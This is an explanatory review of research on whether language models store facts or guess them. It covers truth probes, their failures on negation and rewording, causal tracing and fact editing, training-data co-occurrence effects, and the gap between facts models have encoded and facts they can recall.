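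Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning what true statements about a particular topic, such as companies, look like. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples, gave only 54%. The same classifier trained on BERT's sentence vectors also got 54%, which is evidence against it relying on simple wording cues shared across topics. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate. If so, a truth probe could show which facts a model has learned, including those it fails to give when asked.

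But even a perfect truth probe would not separate stored facts from heuristics, because a model can also judge statements by guessing. Suppose that 60% of the companies in a table are American, 20% Japanese and 20% British. Then 60% of the true statements name the United States, but only 30% of the false ones do, because a false statement about an American company has to name another country. Someone who ignores the company and accepts only the statements that name the United States gets 65% right. Testing on a new topic prevents the probe from learning this rule from its labels, but the hidden states may still indicate how common an answer is.

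### Adding "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B, a larger model, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

| Test statements | Negations in training | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 81–83% | 72–77% |
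| Negated | None | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | From the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. For the last row, the training data included the original versions of the test statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun" labelled as true. It also included correctly labelled negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than chance on the negated facts.

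Negation is a useful test because it reverses the truth of a statement while keeping nearly all of its words. A probe that tracks truth should reverse its answer, while one that detects whether "earth" and "sun" belong together will give the same answer as before and be wrong. An accuracy of 37% means the probe gave the original statement's label 63% of the time, so it mostly behaved as if the "not" were missing. This resembles fastText's success on LAMA, where a link between two names was enough to get the right answer.

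Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and requires only that the probabilities the probe assigns to the two statements add up to about 1 and lie far apart. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation. Its average output was 0.97 for the affirmative statements and 0.04 for the negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

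They argue that more varied training data won't fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and those statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and written like Wikipedia. A probe could track any of these properties and still score well. But the failure on negation seems avoidable. *Truth is Universal*, a follow-up from 2024, reports 94% accuracy on simple statements with a classifier that accounts for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

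### Typos, translation and Yoda speak

A probe may fail on reworded statements because it learned the wrong pattern, even if the model represents truth well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to test the model's representation itself by training a new probe on each altered version of a dataset. They studied ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

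Their datasets were Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of exam or quiz questions (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), in which they joined each question to a right or wrong answer. They altered the text in five ways:

- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every five
- "Yoda speak", as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
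- negation, with the labels reversed to match

They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was to a model by its *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. As a check, the researchers counted how often short sequences from the statements occur in OLMo's published training text. Versions with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences (the correlation between perplexity and frequency was −0.69).

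Haller and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, also called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared a non-linear probe, a linear probe and P(True), the probability that the model itself gives to "correct" when asked about a statement. On the original true-false statements, all three reached at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. They then fitted a line to AUC against perplexity, so a negative slope means that the probe did worse on less familiar text. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe:

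| Model | True-false statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations degrade regardless of the model or dataset. The evidence for this is good for Llama and OLMo but not for Gemma 3 4B, whose slopes are all within one standard error of zero. A flat slope does not necessarily mean that a representation is robust, because a probe that performed poorly from the start cannot get much worse. The researchers therefore left out Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 0.59, when they compared model sizes.

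The slopes also don't show how many points of AUC were lost. The paper calls them standardized, but if both variables were in standard deviations, no slope could be steeper than −1. Comparing slopes between models is therefore risky. If typos raise a large model's perplexity less than a small one's, the same loss of AUC will produce a steeper slope for the large model.

The effect also depended on the type of alteration. For typos, stray punctuation and Yoda speak, AUC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUC sharply, so unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the drops in AUC. Negation left the AUC of both trained probes unchanged.

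Haller and colleagues take the negation result to mean that the earlier failure lay in the probes, not the models' representations. Their test can't establish this, because they trained and tested each new probe only on negated statements. Suppose the hidden state records only whether a statement's terms, such as "earth" and "sun", belong together. A probe trained on affirmative statements could then learn to label related terms true. In a fully negated dataset, the true statements link unrelated things, so a new probe could learn the opposite rule and do as well as before. Mixing affirmative and negated statements would prevent this, since neither rule would work for both. P(True), which has no classifier to retrain, did get worse on negated statements.

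### Is the knowledge brittle, or the probe?

A retrained probe can fail for reasons other than brittle knowledge in the model, which is the explanation Haller and colleagues infer from the falling AUC. They chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, although a model might need more layers to process a garbled sentence. They also probed only the last token, and Yoda speak changes which word comes last.

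The results for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that the probe caused at least part of the decline. On the true-false statements, the slope was −1.53 for the non-linear probe but only −0.37 for P(True), the model's own judgement of the same sentences. With the 8B model, P(True) had the steeper slope (−0.64 against −0.43). If the larger model's knowledge were more brittle, its P(True) slope should have been steeper too. The probe's slope may be steeper for the larger model because that model's hidden states have twice as many numbers, which makes it easier for a probe to fit chance patterns in a few thousand statements.

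The model may also have trouble reading the altered text. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" has 29 characters, and five random typos could make either name unrecognisable. A person who knows the Caribbean well might also fail on such a sentence, but that wouldn't mean their knowledge of geography was brittle. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline when they repeated the analysis on MMLU questions that the model answers correctly, but they selected those questions by their original wording, so the model could still have misread the altered versions. Asking the model to restore the original sentence first would show how often it can read the altered one.

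Natural paraphrases largely avoid the reading problem. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction", a linear probe that separates honest from dishonest answers, on models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. The probe's AUC was almost exactly 1 on the original questions. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models on 106 held-out questions reworded using synonyms, a new sentence structure or translation to another language and back. The probe was not retrained, so it had most likely learned the phrasing of its training questions.

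A probe can fail even when the model has a usable representation of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained on cases where the true answer and the answer the model was told to give always coincide. Such a probe may track the instruction and fail when the two answers differ, although another linear probe can still recover the truth. A probe that works may also rely on features the model hardly uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found an overlap of only about 12% between the features that a truth probe weights most and those that most affect the model's "True" or "False" output.

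### How far an irrelevant edit moves a probe

A probe can depend on wording without making any mistakes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let T be 1 for statements that have the property we want to measure and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 or 0 for some irrelevant feature. Consider the score

s = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose a probe's score is T + αN, where T is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, N is 1 for familiar wording and 0 for unfamiliar wording, and α is 0.5. True statements then score 1.5 or 1, and false ones score 0.5 or 0. AUROC is 1 because every true statement scores higher than every false one, but changing a statement from familiar to unfamiliar wording still shifts its score half as much as changing it from true to false.

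Klein measured this effect in linear probes that predict opinions and occupations from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Human writers or a language model edited each text to change only the irrelevant feature. In the training data, this feature matched the target 90% of the time; for example, 90% of the surgeons might be men and 90% of the nurses women. The table shows the average shift as a share of the gap between the two classes, for probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

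| What the probe should detect | What the edit changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically changed scores by 1–6%, so most of these shifts are much larger than an arbitrary edit would cause. Accuracy did not reliably indicate which probes were sensitive. Two probes could distinguish surgeons from nurses equally well even though one was more than four times as sensitive to gender.

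The probes learned these associations mainly from their training samples. First-person wording is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, but the probes used it when Klein's samples linked the two. When the irrelevant feature and the target were independent in the samples, most of the consistent shift disappeared, though some remained for the restaurant reviews.

Klein did not test truth probes, so these figures don't measure how much their scores would change. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) provides some direct evidence. It found that truth probes often gave different outputs after researchers added context that should not affect whether a statement is true.

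### From TriviaQA to other question sets

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them without retraining on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. They used the probes to assess the models' own answers, up to 32 for each question.

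This avoids a known flaw in HaluEval. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a score based only on the text of the right and wrong answers supplied with HaluEval, with no access to a model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. A model's own answers can still contain clues to whether they are right. For example, its right answers may tend to be shorter.

To remove such clues, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to say whether that word was correct. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers with each word, so the answer alone predicts nothing, and neither does the added word. They compared these *four-class* probes with ordinary ones that read the end of the answer and predict whether it is right. All the probes in this table are small neural networks, and the scores are AUROC, with 0.5 for chance:

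| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Four-class | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four-class | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four-class | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes transfer better in five of six cases, which is evidence against the idea that correctness probes learn only the quirks of one dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the balanced labels may not be the only cause of the improvement. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the four-class probes to answers without the added word, the probes for Gemma still reached 0.70, while those for Llama and Qwen were indistinguishable from chance.

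Balancing the labels does not remove clues that a probe can combine with the added word. Suppose that 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe can then accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones, and be right 70% of the time without any information about the facts. Unlike a linear probe, a neural network can apply this rule to length and the added word as separate inputs, and neural networks were the best probes in most of these tests. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be doing something like this.

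A text-only baseline would help settle the matter, but they did not run one. Their significance test, which shuffles the labels, cannot rule out that the probe relies on clues in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the words of the question. For correctness probes, that classifier should also see the answer and the added word, and be able to combine them.

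Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring probes from such a baseline instead of from chance:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Gemma's probe scored 0.65 on PopQA. With a floor at chance (0.5) and a ceiling of 1, it achieved 30% of the possible improvement over the floor. If a text-only classifier reached 0.60 and that score became the floor, the share would fall to 12.5%. Garg applied floors of this kind to four influential probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the input text largely explained some of their results but not others.

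### What transfer adds to a held-out test set

Accuracy on held-out questions from the same dataset is not enough to show that a probe has learned something general. Gemma's two probes score 0.76 and 0.77 on TriviaQA, but 0.65 and 0.54 on PopQA. The held-out questions share TriviaQA's style, typical answers and mix of famous and obscure subjects, so a probe that has learned these patterns does as well on them as one that has learned something more general. A probe that also succeeds on a different dataset has found a pattern that is not specific to the first.

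That pattern could be how familiar a name is to the model rather than truth. Models probably make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones in any set of trivia questions, so a probe that detects familiarity could transfer well. To rule out clues in the text, researchers would have to train the text-only classifier on TriviaQA and test it on PopQA too, because a clue that works within one dataset may or may not work in the other.

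Rewording can separate truth from particular alternatives if the statements are chosen so that the alternatives give different answers. Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna, so both cities have a strong link to him:

| Statement | True? | Dante linked to the city? |
|---|---|---|
| Dante was born in Florence | Yes | Yes |
| Dante was born in Ravenna | No | Yes |
| Dante was not born in Ravenna | Yes | Yes |
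| Dante was not born in Osaka | Yes | No |

A probe that detects only whether Dante and the city are associated will label the second statement true and the fourth false. A probe that labels all four correctly, and does the same for statements about thousands of people it was not trained on, must be using more than the association between the names. Held-out statements like "Dante was born in Florence" and "Dante was born in Osaka" could not show this, because probes for truth and for association would give the same answers.

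## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

A baseline can show that a fact is guessable, but not whether a particular model guessed it. Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may only link Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that researchers should not treat all correct answers alike. The study looked inside three models for differences between answers they had probably recalled and answers they had probably guessed. Other researchers have compared models' answers with their training data.

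### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- *Generic language modelling*: the model continues a sentence without supplying a fact, as in "Nara also enjoyed success in the".
- *Guesswork*: the model gives an answer of the right type, but changes it when the wording changes. GPT-2 XL answered once that the music label Sonar Kollektiv came from Russia. It comes from Berlin.
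- *Heuristic recall*: the model consistently gives an answer that the name or the prompt suggests, such as Japan for the citizenship of the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi.
- *Exact fact recall*: the model consistently gives a right answer that no such cue seems to explain, such as Singapore for the citizenship of the real Thomas Ong.

They sorted predictions into these cases by checking whether the answer was of the right type, whether it was stable and whether a cue could explain it. They put each question in at least five wordings and counted an answer as stable if it was among the model's top three for five or more of them. To find cues, they used filters for shared words, revealing names and prompt bias, much like those used on LAMA. They also gave each subject a popularity score based on Wikipedia page views in 2019, and assumed that a model was unlikely to have learned facts about subjects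 that scored below 1,000.

| Case | Subjects | Stability | Cues | Examples for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences | Not tested | Not tested | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Obscure LAMA subjects | Top three for one wording only | Not tested | 3,282 |
| Heuristic recall | Invented names | At least five wordings | Exactly one type | 8,352 |
| Exact fact recall | Popular LAMA subjects | At least five wordings | None, and the answer is right | 1,322 |

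The cases depend on the model, so GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B each have their own set. Each wording of a fact counts as a separate example, so GPT-2 XL's 1,322 examples of exact recall come from only 191 facts.

### Causal tracing

The main method in the study, causal tracing, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It measures how much each hidden state affects a factual answer:

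1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", save every hidden state and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer put back the hidden state saved in step 1. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
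4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer, and record how far the probability recovers each time.

The result is often expressed as a share of the loss:

share recovered = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A hidden state that brought it back to 0.462 would have recovered half of the loss.

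Each layer of these models contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Researchers can restore the output of either part alone. They usually do so in several neighbouring layers at once because a single layer contributes too little to have much effect, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

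### Recalled answers look different from guesses

Saynova and colleagues found the same pattern in the exact-recall examples, where the effect peaked clearly in the middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. In the guesswork and generic examples, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristic recall, causal tracing did not single out any position. For these examples too, a second method, which reads off the word that each part of the network promotes, pointed to late feed-forward blocks at the last token. The two Llama models gave similar results.

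Saynova and colleagues also stopped the last token from attending to the subject, nine layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic sentences. It hardly affected heuristic recall, which is surprising, because a model can't guess from a name without using the name. Perhaps the information reached the last token through layers other than the nine that were blocked. They say these small effects need further analysis.

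A mixed dataset can hide the differences between these kinds of example. When the researchers combined 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristic recall and 330 of guesswork, they got Meng and colleagues' pattern again, although two thirds of the examples did not show it on their own. Recalled answers tend to have higher probabilities, which can therefore fall and recover by more. In an average of raw probabilities, one recalled answer that recovers 40 percentage points counts as much as 20 guesses that recover two points each. Averaging the share of the lost probability that is recovered gives the examples more equal weight, and the peak shrinks but doesn't disappear.

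Earlier studies may well have used such mixtures. Many rely on 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right in CounterFact, a dataset from Meng and colleagues. Saynova and colleagues found possible cues in 510 of these, and only about 478 were both popular and free of cues. Eight prompts contain the word "not", including one that says a medical association's expertise "is not in the field of" and counts "medicine" as correct. As Saynova and colleagues acknowledge, the audit does not prove that the earlier findings came from a mixture. But we can't conclude from those findings that every right answer comes from the same process.

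### What the labels may have missed

The labels depend on the researchers' own criteria, and the cases differ in more than how the model reached its answer. All the heuristic examples have invented subjects, while all the exact-recall examples have fairly well-known ones, so the differences inside the model could reflect how familiar a name is. A small neural network trained on the causal-tracing results identified the right case 73–78% of the time, against 25% for chance. This shows that the causal-tracing results do differ between cases, but the network may have been detecting familiar names.

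The filters miss some heuristics. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 stable answers about invented subjects for which no filter found a cue. For example, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The model had no fact to recall, so it must have used some other association. Saynova and colleagues left these answers out of the heuristic set, but similar ones about real people could have entered the exact-recall set. The filters can also remove facts that a model has stored, as on LAMA, possibly including Astrid Lindgren's birthplace.

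Even within a case, predictions with lower probabilities depended more on the last token, so part of the difference between recall and guesswork may be a difference in confidence. A stronger test would compare equally probable answers about equally famous people, some with revealing names and some without.

### Influence and storage

Meng and colleagues supported their account of storage by editing facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that, for instance, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best where the tracing effect for that fact is largest.

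Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found almost no relationship between the tracing effect and how well edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Edits succeeded at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little.

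This means that a successful edit can't confirm where the model stores a fact, since the edit may override the fact without changing the place where it is stored. For the same reason, causal tracing could still be right about the location. But causal tracing identifies hidden states that influence an answer, and a state can do that by passing on information that the model retrieved elsewhere.

Newer models don't seem to have a single site either. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that are enough to produce an answer, but no longer enough if any layer is removed. To test whether a layer was needed to produce Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced its input at her name with the corresponding input for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". In Llama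 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set that also worked. Hochman and colleagues note that a necessary layer may extract the fact or merely transform it into a usable form. The Merkel example also doesn't show whether the model recalled her mother tongue or inferred it from her German-sounding name.

### Estimating the effect of co-occurrence

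Researchers can also look for the source of an answer in the training text, if they have access to it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, did this for 32 models of the BERT family that learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. They tested three simple rules that a model might follow:

- *Exact match*: repeat the object from a sentence that occurred in the training text.
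- *Pattern and object*: give the object that occurs most often with the prompt's wording, whatever the subject.
- *Subject and object*: give the object that shares the most sentences with the subject, whatever the relation. These are the associations that fastText relies on.

A correlation between these counts and a model's answers would not be enough. Paris and France occur together partly because Paris is the capital, so a model that had learned the fact would also give the most frequent companion. The direct test would be to change the counts and train the model again, but that is expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow wherever they believed that one variable affects another. Facts about the world affect which names occur together, the text affects the trained model, and the model and prompt together determine the prediction. If the graph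 is right, it tells researchers which variables Z they have to hold constant to estimate the effect of X on Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. For the rule about subjects and objects, X is whether an object is the one that occurs most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that object as its answer, and Z is how often the subject and object occur together, grouped into five broad ranges.

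For example, Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. These counts fall in the same range, so the researchers can compare how often a model picks each company. They also used prompts for which the usual answer is unlikely to be right, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that ignored the relation would still answer Apple. In their examples, the model answers Apple when asked whose product Safari is and Boeing when asked who bought it, so it doesn't ignore the relation there. But it answers France even to "Paris is not the capital of ___".

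The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| BERT-base with random weights | −0.5 | −2.9 | 0.3 |
| A predictor that is always right | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

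BERT-base is 18.5 percentage points more likely to predict an object if it is the one that co-occurs most often with the subject. This figure is an average difference between matched objects, not a share of predictions, although Elazar and colleagues describe it as 18.54% of BERT's predictions being based on co-occurrence. The last row shows that a model with perfect knowledge of the facts would show almost no effect on this test.

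The effect varies widely between relations, which the averages do not show. Across 25 retrained versions of BERT-base, the effect of subject and object was 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for "capital of", but only 1.9 for birthplaces. Capitals may still be good evidence of stored facts because they are hard to guess, but a stored association between two names could be enough to answer many of the questions.

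The estimates also assume that no unmeasured variable affects both the counts and the predictions, which nobody can test with these data. Shared words could be such a variable. A car called the BMW E9 will occur with "BMW" whenever a sentence gives its full name, and a model could also copy the maker from the name. The graph has no variable for shared words. Elazar and colleagues call the assumption strong and leave it to later work to calculate how much a hidden variable could change the results.

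They also followed their version of RoBERTa through 84 checkpoints. Its LAMA accuracy mostly stayed around 22%, while the exact-match effect rose from about zero to 5.4 points. A model can therefore change how it produces answers while its score stays about the same.

### One fact under several names

If a model has stored a fact about a person, it should be able to use the fact whichever of the person's names a question contains. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* with a dataset, RedirectQA. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 30,560 fact-name pairs.

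All 13 models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, sometimes got a fact right under one name and wrong under another. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor. Changes in spelling or punctuation did the least harm, and aliases and abbreviations did the most. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. Pythia gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. The model may have learned the fact under the nickname, or the nickname may just sound more like a footballer's.

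For ten of the models, the researchers could count names in the training text or a sample of it. They used software that links each mention to a Wikipedia article, then counted how often each name occurred and how often the entity occurred under any name. Accuracy rose with both counts. Frequent entities tend to have frequent names, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship between accuracy and one count after removing what the other count explains.

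| Model and name | Entity's total count | Name's own count |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, article title | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-12B, other names | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 32B, article title | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other names | 0.07 | 0.11 |

In all ten models, accuracy was higher for entities with more mentions overall, even after the researchers accounted for how often the name in the question occurred. This is evidence against pure memorisation of wording. Suppose two footballers have nicknames that each occur 100 times in the training text, but one player also appears 10,000 times under other names. If a model stored facts separately for each name, those other mentions would not help it answer a question that uses the nickname. Some of what a model learns under one name apparently helps it answer questions that use another.

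The evidence is consistent but weak, since a partial correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the remaining variation. Alternative names often share words, such as "Stan Coveleski" and the misspelling "Stan Covaleski", so what a model learns under one name may carry over to another through the shared words, without a link to the person. Frequently mentioned people may also have occupations or nationalities that are easier to guess. Nishida and colleagues conclude that models neither store facts entirely by name nor use them equally well under every name.

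### One fact in several question formats

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) kept the name fixed and varied the task, testing 230 facts in six formats: continuing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer, choosing the wrong answer, and judging a statement true or false. If every format drew on the same stored fact, a model that learned the fact in one format should be able to use it in any other format it could already handle.

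They checked this at 105 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The fact did not appear in the second format by the expected point in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, or in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter version. When a model could already use a fact to produce an answer, the fact carried over to the other format in 40–90% of cases, depending on the formats. When it could use the fact to choose or judge an answer, the range was only 3–42%, excluding transfer to true-or-false questions. Choosing from a list probably takes less knowledge than producing an answer, as fastText's success with candidate lists also suggests.

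The researchers then searched four other models for small groups of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that matter for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off a group found for a country's official language lowered accuracy in the chosen format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When placeholders hid the country in the prompt, restoring only the group's activity from a normal run recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy.

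Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts at least partly by task. Their experiments show that different formats can depend on different parts of the network, but not that each part contains its own copy of the fact. The search rewarded groups of parts for affecting one format but not the others, so it would favour parts that turn a shared fact into a particular kind of answer. Restoring the activity of these parts would restore the answer even if they had received the fact from elsewhere. Causal tracing has the same ambiguity.

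A model seems able to use several of these parts when it writes out its reasoning before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the group for the format in use reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20–72% when it answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging group from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11–31% with reasoning. A direct question in one format can therefore miss a fact that the same model could recall in another way.

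## What accuracy shows about current large language models

Some of the objections to LAMA scores apply less to newer tests. LAMA's answers came from short, skewed lists, and the highest scores came from prompts tuned on other facts. Researchers now usually ask a large language model a plain question, without tuning the prompt, and let it write any answer. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 such questions. Always giving a relation's most common answer scores 5.1% on YAGO-QA, compared with 22.0% on LAMA.

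Names in open questions still contain clues to the answer, and even an untuned prompt can add more. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on an extended version of LAMA-UHN, with four solved examples before each question. Accuracy was 52.1% when the examples came from random relations and 68.7% when they came from the same relation as the question. The same-relation examples may have taught the model what type of answer to give, as examples did for BERT, or which answers are common.

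Large models also use heuristics even when they have better information. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare entities, for example whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. Their answers often contradicted the figures they gave when asked for them. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple regression on popularity, order of mention and co-occurrence predicted the answers better than the models' own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their figures when those figures were more reliable.

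### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study, examined why 13 models get facts wrong. A model may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but fail to recall it (a lost key). The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used two definitions:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. One test asks it to continue the text, and the other adds a question.
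- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four questions that leave out this text. Two ask for the object, and two "reverse" questions ask for the subject.

A model passes if more than half of its eight sampled answers are right. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. In the encoding test, the model sees the text about the band up to the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. For a reverse question, it has to name the band Paterson played in.

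| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without thinking, that is, without first writing out intermediate reasoning. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that future gains may come more from better use of stored knowledge than from larger models or more data.

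Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even if the Wikipedia text made no difference. Real results are not independent, and a substantial gap remains when the model only has to pass both questions about the object. GPT-5 did so for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and passed all four questions for about 65%.

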